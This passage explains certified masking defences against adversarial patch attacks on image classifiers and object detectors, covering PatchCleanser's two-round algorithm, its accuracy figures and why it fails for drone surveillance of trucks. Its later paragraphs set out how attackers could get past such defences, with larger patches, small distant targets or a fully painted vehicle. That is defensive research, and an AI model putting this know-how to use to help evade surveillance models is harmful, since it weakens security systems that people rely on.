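The other middle position keeps the mathematical proof but lets the attacker alter the pixels inside one patch as much as he likes, as long as the patch covers no more than a set share of the image. This describes a sticker much better than an L-infinity budget does.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) describes a defence of this kind for classifiers. The software covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs the model to get a label, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. It chooses the positions so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If all the labels agree, the software returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each masked image with a minority label and adds a second mask in each position in turn. If a minority label stays the same under every second mask, the software returns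 it. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

The proof covers any image that the model labels correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch to such an image, one of the first masks hides it, so the correct label always appears in the first round. A wrong minority label cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks also hides the patch and restores the correct label. With 36 mask positions, the developer must check 666 combinations for each image, including each mask paired with itself.

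On ImageNet, for a square patch of up to 2% of the pixels, the best version labelled 83.9% of ordinary images correctly. For 62.1% of images, its answer was correct and provably could not be changed by any such patch. A later system, *ObjectSeeker* (2023), uses masks to protect object detectors and proves that a patch within the limit cannot hide some objects. It lowers performance on ordinary images by only about one percentage point.

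Two per cent of a 224 by 224 image is a square about 32 pixels wide. The 50 by 50 patch that fooled a standard classifier 39% of the time covers 5%, so the proof would not apply to it. With 36 mask positions, a drone that processes 30 frames a second would also have to run its model at least 1,080 times a second.

Distance causes a more basic problem for surveillance. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a drone camera, and from 120 metres up, a truck 2.5 metres wide and 7 metres long would appear in its images as about 15 by 41 pixels. Two masks, each at least 32 pixels wide, could cover the whole truck. The model could not then recognise it, so *PatchCleanser* could prove nothing about that image.

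A developer could lower the limit, say to a patch a quarter the size of the truck, and might then get a proof that holds against a crew with one small sheet of printed material. But the crew can also paint the rest of the truck, and no masking defence can give a proof against an attacker who controls the target's entire visible surface.
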